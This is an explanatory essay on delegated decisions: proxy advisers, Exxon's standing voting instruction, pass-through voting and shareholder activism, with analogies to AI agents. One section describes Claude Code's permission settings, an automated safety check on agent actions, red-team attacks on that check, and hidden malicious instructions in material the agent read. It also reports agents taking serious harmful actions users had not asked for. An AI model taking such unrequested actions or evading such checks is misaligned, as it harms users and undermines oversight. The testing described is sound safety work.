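The advisers' influence on pay votes has since declined. The pay consultancy Semler Brossy measures this influence in EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (2026) as the gap in support between pay plans an adviser backs and those it opposes. In the Russell 3000, the gap fell from 27.7 points in 2021 to 19.8 partway through the 2026 season, and among the 500 largest companies it fell from 29.9 to 22.6.

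The gap reflects both the adviser's influence and the quality of the plans, so it would also shrink if advisers began to oppose milder cases. But Malenko and Shen found that the raw gap was close to their causal estimate for 2010 and 2011, so it is a reasonable guide. Semler Brossy also reports that ISS has recently opposed many more plans to issue shares to employees, yet shareholders still reject only two or three in most years. Semler Brossy attributes the decline partly to political pressure on the advisers and partly to large fund managers building their own voting teams.

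### Votes that nobody looks at

Robo-voting is when an investor always votes as an adviser recommends. Matsusaka and Shu examined over 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds from 2008 to 2021, and counted a fund family as a robo-voter if at least 99 per cent of its votes followed the recommendations. In 2021 a third of families were robo-voters. About 22 per cent of all families followed ISS, 4 per cent followed Glass Lewis and 6 per cent followed the company's managers.

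These were mostly small fund families, and they cast only about 2 per cent of the votes. Their share of the vote exceeded the winning margin in fewer than 2 per cent of elections. Matsusaka and Shu warn that they could not count pension funds, or funds that study a few issues and vote automatically on the rest.

The American Council for Capital Formation's *The Realities of Robo-Voting* counted 175 asset managers, together managing more than $5 trillion, that followed ISS over 95 per cent of the time. Companies fund the council, and many executives dislike proxy advisers. The count also has the same weakness as an approval rate, because a fund that read every proposal could often agree with ISS too. ISS opposed only 12.7 per cent of the pay plans in Malenko and Shen's sample, and most other ballot items are routine.

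Voting against an adviser's standard recommendations is equally poor evidence that somebody at the fund is paying attention. Using Glass Lewis's records, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) found in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* that about 80 per cent of its client funds received recommendations based on their own rules. These custom recommendations differed from the standard ones on more than 20 per cent of ballots. For example, a fund can tell Glass Lewis to oppose any director with more than four board seats. The software then votes against such directors even if nobody at the fund has heard of them.

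Glass Lewis's records also show whether software submitted a vote automatically or a person submitted it by hand. Hu and colleagues treat manual votes as a sign of attention, although someone can submit one without reading. In the same fund family, funds with their own rules voted by hand less often than the others, but their rate rose more when a meeting was contentious, for instance when an adviser opposed the managers. Among funds that voted by hand equally often, those with their own rules cast a larger share of those votes at contentious meetings.

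The rules therefore seem to replace thought about routine votes and free some time for difficult ones. The funds chose whether to write rules, so some of the difference may come from better staff at the funds that wrote them. Still, the evidence suggests that a standing instruction need not make its owner less careful if it separates ordinary decisions from those that need a person.

### Conflicts of interest and two dominant firms

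ISS advises investors on how to vote on companies' proposals and also sells consulting services to companies. A company that buys advice on its pay plan may expect a more favourable recommendation, and ISS may want to keep it as a customer. Malenko and Malenko cite a 2014 study by Li, which found that ISS favoured managers less after Glass Lewis entered the market. Also in 2014, the SEC's staff issued guidance requiring advisers to disclose conflicts to their clients, but disclosure helps only clients who read it.

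Even advisers that do no consulting can distort their advice in order to sell it. A recommendation is worth more to investors when the vote is close, and *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) argues that a profit-seeking adviser therefore gains from tilting its recommendations against the likely result. In *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), investors care to different degrees about profit and social aims, and advisers fit their advice to the average. Suppose 70 of 100 investors care only about profit and the other 30 care a great deal about the climate. Advice that suits the average gives the climate some weight, so if everybody follows it, the 70 may help to pass a proposal they would have rejected if they had studied it.

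The market is unusually concentrated. Shu calculated that in 2021 ISS advised on 48 per cent of the assets in his data and Glass Lewis on 42 per cent. Spreading the cost of research over many clients makes advice cheap, but it also keeps newcomers out. A new adviser must spend the same $3 million on research, and with only 100 clients it would have to charge each one $30,000 instead of $3,000.

The critics' stronger complaint is about accuracy. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that the leading advisers don't publish how they develop their guidelines or any tests of whether their recommendations are right. Keel (2026), in *ExxonMobil Is Headed Home*, found it hard to see why ISS opposed Exxon's move to Texas law but supported a small gas company's similar move days earlier. ISS had explained that the small company would also start electing its whole board every year.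 Keel is a lawyer at Jones Day, which advises companies, but a proxy adviser that published test results could answer such complaints with evidence instead of relying on its reputation.

The advisers reply that they mostly carry out their clients' wishes. At an SEC meeting in 2018, the head of ISS said that it voted 87 per cent of its shares under the clients' own policies. Shu also found that advisers tend to change a recommendation after many investors disagree with it. Clients therefore influence advisers too, although the smallest clients, who have the least time to write a policy or argue with the adviser, probably do so least.

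### Regulators, courts and in-house AI tools

In 2020 the SEC tried to regulate proxy advisers as if they were soliciting votes. Its rules would have required them to share their advice with companies and investors at the same time, but the SEC rescinded most of the rules in 2022. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court held in *ISS v. SEC* that selling voting advice is not solicitation, which removed the SEC's main legal basis for supervising the firms.

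Several states then passed their own laws. A Texas law of 2025 requires an adviser to disclose when it relies on "nonfinancial factors" and to send any recommendation against a company to that company at the same time as to clients. Kansas, Indiana, Kentucky and Oklahoma passed similar laws in 2026. Federal courts have temporarily blocked the Texas, Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma laws at the advisers' request, but none has issued a final ruling. One argument that persuaded the judges was that the duties apply only when an adviser disagrees with the managers.

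That argument also has force apart from the American constitution. If a law adds work and legal risk only when an adviser recommends voting against the managers, it gives the adviser a reason to agree with them. Small advisers face a greater risk, because the Texas order protects only ISS and Glass Lewis.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Labor to examine the advisers, in Executive Order 14366. The Labor Department said in April 2026 that advisers whose recommendations reach certain pension plans may owe those plans a duty of loyalty and care. In August the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter that had reassured ISS about antitrust law. It noted that the two firms have over 90 per cent of the market, but did not find that ISS had broken the law.

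A duty of care would suit inattentive clients better than the state laws, because it applies whichever way the adviser recommends. Breaking up the market is less certain to help. In Malenko and Malenko's model, lower fees improve votes only if the advice is good enough, and with more firms, each would have less money for research.

Ahmadi (2026) reports in *2026 Proxy Season* that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo announced in January that they would step back from proxy advisers and rely on their own AI-powered voting platforms. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis is replacing its standard recommendations with customised advice.

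An in-house AI tool could make a fund manager's mistakes less like those of other managers. If JPMorgan's system is wrong about a merger, ISS's clients won't necessarily be wrong too. But this advantage shrinks if several managers build their tools on the same AI model and feed it the same company reports. JPMorgan is also a bank that does business with many of the companies it votes on, so moving the work in-house may replace the adviser's conflicts of interest with its own. A manager could test its tool by running it on several years of past ballots, comparing the results with votes its specialists had studied carefully, and giving the specialists every ballot on which the two disagree.

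### Exxon's standing instruction

Small shareholders seldom buy advice, and most do not vote. In September 2025 the oil company ExxonMobil began letting its individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends. American rules normally limit a proxy to a single annual meeting, but the SEC's staff wrote that it would not recommend enforcement action against Exxon.

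Exxon's retail voting programme offers two versions of its standing instruction, according to Wilson's *ExxonMobil's Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* (2026). One covers every item on the ballot, and the other leaves out contested director elections and transactions that need shareholder approval. Joining is free, and Exxon must remind participants every year that they are enrolled (JD Supra, *SEC No-Action Letter Offers Path to Increased Voting Among Retail Shareholders*). Participants can leave at any time. However, according to Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025), a company may refuse to process departures for a coming meeting once it has filed its proxy statement, though a shareholder can still override the instruction by voting at that meeting. Professional advisers who vote for clients cannot join.

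The law firm Davis Polk, which helped design the programme, argues that most individuals lack the time to evaluate proposals and throw the papers away. Many of them probably support the board. Exxon estimates that individuals own about 40 per cent of its shares and leave three-quarters of those unvoted. By 1 March 2026, more than 100,000 people, together holding over 3 per cent of the company's shares, had joined the programme.

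Critics object that the instruction can only support the board. The New York City Comptroller, acting for the city's police pension fund, put a proposal on the 2026 ballot that asked for several independent options, which might have included a standing vote against the managers' recommendations. The comptroller argued, in a case published by the investor network PRI, that individual investors do not always agree with boards and that in 2025 they supported environmental and social proposals more often than institutions did.

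Exxon replied that other options would conflict with state law and the board's duties. In its *Comment on New York City Comptroller's Politically Motivated Attempt to Mislead Shareholders* (2026), it also denied any connection between the programme and the company's proposal to move its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. The two were separate, but participants who had chosen the broader version automatically voted for the move unless they overrode the instruction.

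On 27 May the comptroller's proposal failed with 23.5 per cent of the votes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). Shareholders approved the company's legal move to Texas with 71.3 per cent, although ISS and Glass Lewis had opposed it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Exxon wins shareholder backing for legal move to Texas*.

The programme's votes counted against the comptroller's proposal to change it, but they were too few to decide that vote or the one on the move to Texas. If 70 per cent of Exxon's shares voted, including 3 per cent through the programme, then without the programme's votes support would have been a little under 25 per cent for the comptroller's proposal and about 70 per cent for the move.

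If the owners of all the unvoted individual shares joined the programme, about 30 per cent of the company's shares would always be voted with the board. Even if every other share were voted, opponents of the board would then need 71 per cent of those votes for a simple majority. Broadridge said at the beginning of 2026 that it was discussing similar programmes with other companies.

Two shareholder groups asked the SEC to withdraw its approval of ExxonMobil's retail voting program (As You Sow, *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote*, 2025). A Florida police pension fund also sued, and a federal judge has transferred that case to Texas (Law360, *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*).

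People who join Exxon's program make one decision, which they can reverse. After that, their standing instruction is designed to vote with the board every time. Exxon's yearly reminder helps people who have forgotten they are enrolled, but it doesn't show whether the board has since proposed something they would dislike.

### Letting savers choose a policy

Some fund managers offer pass-through voting, which lets eligible clients choose a voting policy for their part of the fund instead of leaving all the votes to the manager's judgment. BlackRock has begun to offer it, and Ahmadi reports that several managers are expanding the choice.

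A saver might choose among a policy that usually supports boards, one that stresses environmental aims and one that is strict on executives' pay. That single choice then applies to thousands of ballots. Exxon's programme also spares her from deciding each vote, but it covers only one company and suits her only if she agrees with its board.

Pass-through voting does not remove the need for an adviser. Hu and colleagues note that institutions that take up the option often rely on customised recommendations, so the choice of policy may move influence from the fund manager to whoever writes the policies. Rational apathy also remains, since a saver who has not bothered to compare the policies may choose none, and the manager then normally keeps voting for her. Managers can make the choice easier by describing each policy through a few past votes on which the policies differed, so that savers can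 compare the results without reading the rules.

### Permissions that never expire

Users of AI agents write standing instructions too, often in a moment of irritation. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission to run a command, users can choose "don't ask again". They can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62 per cent of users had chosen "don't ask again" or switched off the permission checks at some point, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

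About half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule themselves, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allow much more than they appear to. For example, a developer who is tired of approving tests may allow every command that starts a Python program. Because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs, this rule permits almost anything. Anthropic found such rules to be common. A shareholder who joins Exxon's programme can at least see which kinds of ballot item the chosen version covers.

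On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans. A separate AI check examines each action and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. While automatic approval is on, the check ignores very broad rules, including the one for Python. Users who had already chosen another default keep it unless they agree to change. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

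Besides the experiment in which paid testers missed most dangerous commands, there is other evidence that the change improves safety. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 per cent of those with automatic approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not asked for, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also commissioned tests from two firms. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, designed attacks on the check, and the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on.

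The main differences between these standing instructions are who writes them and whether they can refuse.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Can it refuse? | If the principal does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon's programme | The board | No | The shares usually go unvoted |
| A policy chosen by a saver | The fund manager or an adviser | Yes | The fund manager votes |
| "Don't ask again" | The user | No, for the commands it covers | The agent's current mode applies |
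| Automatic approval in Claude Code | Anthropic | Yes | Automatic approval applies |

Anthropic and Exxon's board each wrote the rule for approving their own side's proposals, but Anthropic's automatic check does block the company's own agent. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. An automatic rule that sometimes blocks an action can be a better safeguard than a person who hardly ever does. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

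Anthropic also has a clear commercial interest in automatic approval. It reports that users with automatic approval complete about 25 per cent more pieces of work, and an agent that stops less often is a more attractive product. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though it does not make the default wrong.

### What an adviser could do for AI principals

A consumer association could recommend settings for the man whose AI assistant orders his groceries. These might cap weekly spending, forbid replacing an item with a more expensive one, and make his permission lapse every three months. If he prefers good food to low prices, he could choose a version that allows more expensive replacements. He would spend ten minutes choosing instead of five minutes a week checking baskets, and the association could spread the work of testing the settings over all its members.

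The adviser should not depend on the developer for money. A firm that charged developers for a certificate and also advised their customers would have the same conflict of interest as ISS, which sells consulting to the companies it assesses. Charging only users would be better, though each user would pay more. The adviser should also publish its accuracy, which it can measure by testing a recommended setting on a thousand past orders with known mistakes and counting how many mistakes the setting catches.

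The insurer's adviser would mainly judge whether each new version of the claims assistant is safe to accept. Suppose twenty insurers use the same assistant, and a thorough test costs £60,000 and catches 70 per cent of bad versions. If they split the cost equally, each pays £3,000. An insurer could instead run its own quick test, which catches only 10 per cent.

| What the insurers do | Chance that they catch a bad version |
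|---|---|
| Each runs a quick test and tells nobody | 10% for each insurer |
| All follow one adviser | 70% |
| Each runs a quick test and warns the others | 88% |
| All use the adviser, run quick tests and share the results | 96% |

The figures assume that the tests miss different faults, so the benefit of sharing would be smaller in practice. An insurer is better off with the adviser than alone. But if all twenty stop testing because they have an adviser, they lose the chance that one of them would notice a fault the adviser missed, and when the adviser is wrong, all twenty install the same bad version in the same month.

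Malenko and Malenko's argument applies only partly to the insurers. Shareholders' independent mistakes can cancel out because the majority decides for everyone, whereas each insurer makes its own decision and bears its own loss. When the insurers all follow one adviser, they lose early warning of its mistakes. The adviser's contract could require each client to run a small test on its own claims and report the result, and the adviser could tell all of them about any unexplained difference. Without that requirement, clients who buy the advice mainly to show a regulator that they took care would have no reason to run the test.

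Somebody must also decide what happens when a client does not reply. Under a term the developer wrote, the insurer now accepts a new version unless it objects within thirty days. The adviser could persuade its twenty clients to demand together that the old version stay in use until each client accepts the new one. The insurer may then keep an outdated version by neglect, which can also do harm if the update fixes a security fault. An exception for urgent repairs, confirmed by the adviser rather than the developer, would deal with most such cases.

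An expiry date on a standing permission protects a user whose circumstances have changed without his noticing. The SEC's limit of one meeting per proxy gave shareholders this protection, and Exxon's yearly reminder is a weaker substitute. Permission given to an AI should also lapse when the developer replaces the model, because the user based it on the old model's record. To spare him from approving every request again, the new model could first redo a sample of his past tasks and show him only the results that differ.

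The city's residents could have a choice like the saver's. The council could publish three policies for ranking road repairs, which would give priority to accidents, the busiest streets or the worst surfaces. Residents would choose one when they pay their council tax, and an engineer independent of the supplier would check that the system follows the winning policy. Most residents would probably still not choose, and those who did might be unlike the rest. If the council kept its current ranking for everyone who stayed silent, officials would in effect vote on their behalf, as a fund manager does for savers who pick no policy. It would be fairer to count only the choices residents make, publish how many there were and ask again every two years.

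## Leaving room for activists and takeovers

Small shareholders are hardly more active than the city's residents, yet they sometimes gain when another investor does the work of changing the company. That investor expects to profit from the change, and the other owners share the result in proportion to their holdings. This can happen only if the challenger has enough to gain and the rules allow the challenge.

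### Buying a badly run company

The legal scholar Henry Manne answered Berle and Means in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). He argued that a badly run company is cheap, which gives somebody a reason to buy it and replace the managers.

Suppose a company has 10 million shares that would be worth $15 each under good managers. Its current managers run it badly, so the shares trade at $10. A buyer who gets all the shares for $12 pays $120 million for a company that will soon be worth $150 million. The old shareholders gain $2 a share, including those who never read the company's reports. Managers who want to keep their jobs also have a reason to keep the price up before any buyer appears, because a lower price makes the company more attractive to buy.

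McChesney (1999) explains in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* that when Manne wrote, economists saw mergers mainly as a way to gain market power or cut production costs. Manne treated control of a company as a valuable asset in itself. He thought the greatest benefits of takeovers probably went to "those least conscious of it", a description that fits inattentive shareholders.

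His argument depends on the share price reflecting how well the managers do their jobs. The price often does, but Baxter's shares hardly moved for two months after the company published its warning about the infusion pump. The argument also depends on shareholders selling to the buyer at a price that leaves the buyer a profit.

### Why small shareholders refuse a good offer

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that shareholders may not sell at a price below what their shares would be worth after the takeover. Suppose the buyer offers $12 a share if holders of more than half the shares accept. Someone with 100 shares knows that her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so she compares what each share will be worth to her if she sells it and if she keeps it.

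| | The bid succeeds | The bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the offer | $12 | $10 |
| She keeps her shares | $15 | $10 |

A small shareholder does at least as well by keeping her shares, whatever the others do. If every small shareholder reasons like this, the bid fails and the shares stay at $10. Only an offer of $15 would succeed, and then the buyer would pay $150 million for a company worth $150 million. If the research, lawyers and reorganisation cost $8 million, the buyer loses that amount. So nobody bids, although new managers would add $50 million to the company's value.

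Grossman and Hart propose a rule in the company's charter that keeps shareholders who refuse to sell from getting the full gain from a takeover. Suppose the rule lets a successful bidder take value worth $4 a share from them. A share kept after the takeover is then worth $11, so shareholders accept $12 and the buyer makes a profit. But if the rule lets the bidder take too much, shareholders might sell for less than their shares were worth before the offer. If the bidder may take $6, a kept share is worth $9, and shareholders who fear being left with one might accept $9.50.

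The free-rider problem also has more exceptions than the table suggests. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* drops the assumption that everyone knows in advance whether a bid will succeed. If the buyer offers $12 without conditions, a shareholder can take $12 for certain or keep a share that will be worth $15 if the bid succeeds and $10 if it fails. She should sell if she thinks the chance of success is below 40 per cent, and enough such sales can make the bid succeed. Free-riding is also harder for holders who own enough shares to affect the result.

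A merger that the board negotiates and the shareholders approve avoids the problem, because it binds everyone, including those who voted against it. But it helps little when the board wants to keep the buyer out, which is the case Manne had in mind. Poison pills and state laws made such hostile bids harder from the 1980s. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the empirical research, concludes that the hostile takeover market produces "no meaningful benefits at all". That may be too harsh, since it is difficult to measure how many managers worked harder to avoid a bid that never came. Still, the evidence does not support relying on takeovers alone to protect shareholders.

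### A stake bought in advance

Shleifer and Vishny (1986), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, offered a partial solution. An investor who already owns a large minority of the shares profits from the rise in their value, even if she makes nothing on the shares she buys later. If she owns a fraction a of the company, the improvement is worth G in total and the effort costs her C, she should act when

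a × G > C

If a takeover would gain shareholders $50 million and cost the bidder $8 million, she needs to own more than 16 per cent of the shares beforehand to come out ahead. If she owns 20 per cent, she can offer the other shareholders the full $15 a share and still gain $10 million on her original shares, or $2 million after costs. The others gain $40 million without doing anything.

She can instead keep her 20 per cent and campaign for new directors or a new strategy, without buying the company. The arithmetic is then the same except for the cost of the campaign. *Activism and Takeovers* (Burkart and Lee, 2019) starts from this equality and then examines what happens when the owner can choose how much effort to make.

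In their example, an investor owns a tenth of a company that is now worth nothing. She could raise its value to 100 at a cost of 7, or to 200 at a cost of 20. If she bids for control, she ends up with at least half the shares, so she will choose the larger improvement. The small holders foresee this and refuse to sell for less than a price based on 200. Her only gain is then the 20 on her original tenth, which just covers her costs. If she campaigns with her tenth instead, the larger improvement would earn her 10 more than the smaller one but cost her 13 more, so she chooses the smaller one and makes a profit of 3. The campaign is more profitable for her, even though a takeover would raise the company's value by twice as much.

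Burkart and Lee find that an activist can often do better still by pressing the board to sell the whole company to someone else. A merger approved by the board overcomes the free-rider problem, and the buyer has reason to make larger improvements because it owns all the shares.

Nickolay Gantchev's 2013 study of 1,492 activist campaigns, cited by Burkart and Lee, put the average cost at $10.5 million, about a third of the activist's gross return. An activist with 9 per cent of the shares would need to add about $117 million to a company's value to recover that sum. A $2 billion company would have to rise in value by under 6 per cent, but a $100 million company would have to more than double. At a very large company the obstacle is the price of the stake, since 9 per cent of a $100 billion company is worth $9 billion.

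### Persuading the funds

An activist with 9 per cent of the votes cannot win an election without other shareholders' support. In *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (2013), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon argued that large funds will often provide it. They describe these funds as rationally reticent. A fund manager has little to gain from studying a company and starting a campaign, but can judge a proposal without much work once an activist has done the research and put it to a vote. The activist specialises in finding the problem, and the funds decide whether the proposed solution is good.

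Hedge fund managers earn far more than index fund managers for the same improvement in a company. Many activists run hedge funds, private funds for institutions and wealthy people that typically charge 2 per cent of assets a year plus 20 per cent of profit. On a profit of $10 million, the hedge fund manager earns a performance fee of $2 million. An index fund manager who charges 0.1 per cent of assets a year earns an extra $10,000 a year from the same gain.

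*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) reports a pattern that fits this division of labour. The median activist's largest stake was 9.1 per cent, and only about one in twenty reached 31.5 per cent or more. The activists' targets had more institutional owners and more analysts following them than similar companies did, so there were more informed people to persuade.

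A challenger with a small stake can help defeat a merger. In 2025 the investment firm Two Seas Capital, which held 6.2 per cent of the data centre company Core Scientific, argued that a takeover offer from CoreWeave was too low, and shareholders rejected it. Broadwood Partners led similar opposition to the sale of the eye-lens maker STAAR Surgical with 27.5 per cent, according to EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026). Both boards had approved the deals. The other shareholders did not need to find the flaws themselves, but they needed a vote and some reason to trust the challenger.

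### What happens to the companies activists target

Brav and colleagues gathered about 1,000 activist campaigns in the United States from 2001 to 2006. They dated the start of each campaign from the report that an investor must file with the SEC after buying more than 5 per cent of a listed company with the aim of influencing it. From twenty trading days before the report to twenty after, the target's shares rose by about 7 per cent more than expected from the market's movements. The shares did not lose this gain over the following year.

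The gain was about 8.5 per cent when the activist wanted the company sold and 6 per cent when the activist wanted a change in business strategy. Demands for larger dividends, more borrowing or better governance brought no statistically significant gain. Activists reached at least some of their goals in two-thirds of cases, and fewer than 30 per cent of campaigns were openly hostile.

Managers had reason to dislike the campaigns. In the year after one began, chief executives' pay fell by about $1 million on average, and their chance of leaving rose by almost 10 percentage points. Shares in companies without long-term debt rose at least as much as others, so shareholders' gains did not seem to come at lenders' expense.

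Critics objected that activists push up the share price by cutting long-term investment, then sell before the damage appears. Martin Lipton, a lawyer who defends boards against activists, challenged researchers to look beyond the first two years. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) responded by following the targets of 2,040 campaigns between 1994 and 2007 for up to five years.

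Their main measure was Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the money recorded in its books:

Q = (market value of the shares + debt) ÷ (book value of the shares + debt)

If a company's books show $60 million of shareholders' money and $40 million of debt, and its shares trade for $90 million in total, its Q is 1.3. The average target's Q was 0.47 below its industry's in the year of the activist campaign and 0.14 below five years later. For a company with $100 million on its books, this would narrow a gap of $47 million to $14 million. Return on assets was 2.5 points below the industry average in the year of the campaign and 0.4 points below five years later.

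Bebchuk and colleagues found no sign that the shares of targeted companies did badly in the five years after a campaign, or in the three years after the activist sold. Nor did they find long-term damage after hostile campaigns or after those that led companies to invest less and pay out more. The evidence of higher earnings was weaker than the evidence of higher market value. In their strictest comparison, which allowed for each company's history and for events in its industry that year, return on assets was not significantly higher than in the year before the campaign.

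### Whether the activists caused the improvement

Activists choose their targets, so the companies they buy into might have recovered without them. Suppose 100 companies have had a bad year and 50 of them will recover on their own. A fund that is good at spotting likely recoveries buys into 20, of which 15 recover. Of the 80 it passed over, 35 recover. Although the fund changed nothing, 75 per cent of its companies recovered, compared with 44 per cent of the rest.

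The targets' results were falling before the activists arrived, and Bebchuk and colleagues interpret the later rise as a reversal of that trend. But companies often rebound after an unusually bad spell, and comparing a company with its own average does not fully remove this effect.

Brav and colleagues checked whether investors were only reacting to news that a skilled fund thought the shares were cheap. For some targets, the fund had already disclosed a substantial stake without announcing a campaign. When it later announced one, the shares rose nearly as much as those of other targets. Share prices also fell after an activist left only if its campaign had failed. Both findings suggest that investors valued the campaign itself and not only the news that the fund thought the shares were cheap, though investors can be wrong about what a campaign will achieve.

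Companies also disappear from the data. About 49 per cent of the targets stopped being listed within five years, compared with 42 per cent of similar companies. Most of those targets had been bought by another company. Bebchuk and colleagues had figures on Q for 1,611 targets in the year of the campaign but for only 831 five years later. They argue that the missing companies are unlikely to make the results look better than they were.

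Martijn Cremers and his co-authors compared companies targeted by activists with companies that had looked similar beforehand but were not targeted, and found that the untargeted companies improved more. In 2019 Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure matched targets with companies whose results had followed the same path before the campaign, and the improvement in operating results disappeared. They also found that the long-term gains in share prices came from the smallest fifth of targets, which were worth about $22 million on average. The other four-fifths had no significant gain.

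An average that counts every company equally can overstate owners' overall gain when the gains are concentrated in small companies. Suppose 20 targets worth $20 million each gain 30 per cent, and 80 targets worth $1 billion each gain nothing. The average company gains 6 per cent, but the owners of all the companies together gain only about 0.15 per cent.

DeHaan and his co-authors found no long-term harm to shareholders either. On the evidence as a whole, shareholders should not expect much from activism at a large company that many people already watch. The gains at tiny companies may be partly chance, since their share prices are erratic, but they fit the estimate by Heath and colleagues that fund managers' contacts raised value most at small companies. Funds also watch these companies least.

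### Campaigns and settlements in 2026

Activists launched far fewer campaigns in 2026, by the count that Marchis-Mouren and Lapore give for companies in the Russell 3000.

| Year | Campaigns | Proxy contests among them | Other campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 376 | 26 | 350 |
| 2025 | 254 | 46 | 208 |
| 2026 (to 30 June) | 95 | 36 | 59 |

In a proxy contest, the activist asks shareholders to vote against the board's wishes. Nearly all the other campaigns in 2024 consisted of public letters, which shareholders could file without running a full contest. In January 2026 the SEC's staff said it would object to such filings from holders with less than $5 million of shares. The decline in campaigns is therefore mostly a decline in these letters. There were still more proxy contests than in 2024. Of the 36 contests, 32 sought some board seats and four sought control. Only two took place at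 S&P 500 companies.

Saffari's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026), written for the consultancy Anteris Advisors, counts 98 activist campaigns that ended in 2026, only six of which went to a vote. The activists gained 58 board seats, 57 of them through settlements. Diligent counts 85 seats, but it also found that activists won only one at the ballot. Saffari attributes part of the pattern to the rule that puts both sides' candidates on one ballot, which has made it easier to win a single seat and nearly impossible to win a majority.

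Settlements spare passive shareholders the expense of a fight, which they would partly pay for through the company. But the board and the activist negotiate the settlement without the other shareholders, who may get a director they would not have chosen. They can vote against him at the next annual meeting, but he will probably be running unopposed as the board's own candidate.

Passive shareholders can also attract a challenger by voting against executives' pay. Among companies that lost their pay vote in 2025, about 12 per cent had faced an activist by the time of Saffari's review, compared with 5 per cent of companies generally. Companies that lose such votes tend to have other problems, so the vote may not have caused the campaigns, but an activist can see from it that the other shareholders are unhappy.

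Some challengers hold very small stakes. Federal rules let someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years put a proposal on the company's ballot. According to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026), the individual investor John Chevedden filed more than 260 proposals in 2026, including two-thirds of all governance proposals. Most failed, and companies left some off the ballot because of procedural mistakes. But most of the 30 shareholder proposals that won a majority dealt with subjects he regularly raises, such as the right to call a special meeting.

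Chevedden can do this because the right to ask is easy for him to use, and because he evidently cares about it for reasons other than profit. Companies can sometimes restrict this right. Texas law, for example, lets companies based there limit who may submit proposals, which gives shareholders a reason to be cautious about approving a move to Texas.

### What a challenger needs

An outsider can make up for other people's inattention only under certain conditions, and the cases above suggest four:

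- a stake that pays, meaning that the challenger's own gain exceeds the cost of the effort;
- access to information good enough to find the problem and prove it to others;
- a vote to appeal to, or another way to put the question to people who can decide it;
- power to replace the agent, or at least to make the agent fear replacement.

Shareholders usually have all of these at a company with dispersed ownership and published accounts. A controlling family can remove the last two, because no outsider can outvote it. A poison pill weakens the first by making it expensive to build a large stake.

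A challenger also has to want roughly what the other owners want. Passive owners can trust an activist largely because his shares rise by the same percentage as theirs. This shared interest is weaker if he has a business that deals with the company, as Mackay did when he asked for a seat on AT&T's board.

### Challengers to an AI system

Shareholders of AI companies already challenge them. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore count 24 shareholder proposals about AI in the first half of 2026, of which 15 went to a vote and none passed. Proposals about AI's effects on water, energy, climate commitments and data practices averaged between 10 and 22 per cent support, while those asking for new oversight structures got between 0 and 4 per cent or never reached a vote. But these shareholders do not represent the developer's customers. If an assistant's default settings favour expensive brands, and the brands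 pay the developer for this, the shareholders gain from the bias.

A customer needs a challenger who gains when the customer does. The table compares four candidates.

| Challenger | What it stands to gain | What it can see | Whom it can persuade | Can it replace the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI supplier | The customer's fees | What the customer shows it | The customer | Yes, if the customer agrees |
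| Fault finder paid by bounty | The prize | What any user can see | Whoever offers the prize | No |
| Consumer association | Members' fees and reputation | Records its members pool | Members, journalists, regulators | Only if members leave |
| Outside tester | A fee | What the contract allows | Whoever hired it | No |

A rival supplier is the closest equivalent to Manne's buyer. It profits from discovering that the insurer's claims assistant overpays by £240,000 a year, because it can use the finding to win the contract. The free-rider problem that stops takeovers does not arise, because the insurer receives the whole gain and decides alone.

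The insurer can still keep rivals out without meaning to. At present only the developer's software can read the insurer's claim histories, so a rival could not show that it would do better. Switching costs also protect the developer. If changing systems would cost the insurer £300,000 and a contract lasts three years, switching pays only if a rival's assistant at the same price is worth over £100,000 a year more to the insurer. A copy of the records in a common format would help rivals show what they can do and make switching cheaper.

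Rivals exaggerate, so the insurer should test what they say. Five months before each renewal, early enough to give the ninety days' notice, it could invite two of them to process 2,000 past claims whose correct amounts it already knows, with customers' names removed, and run the present assistant on the same claims. Rivals will stop taking part if they never win. A supplier that spends £10,000 on a test to win a contract worth £50,000 in profit needs at least a one-in-five chance of winning to break even, so an insurer that doesn't intend to switch may have to pay the rivals' costs. Someone other than the claims director who chose the assistant should judge the results.

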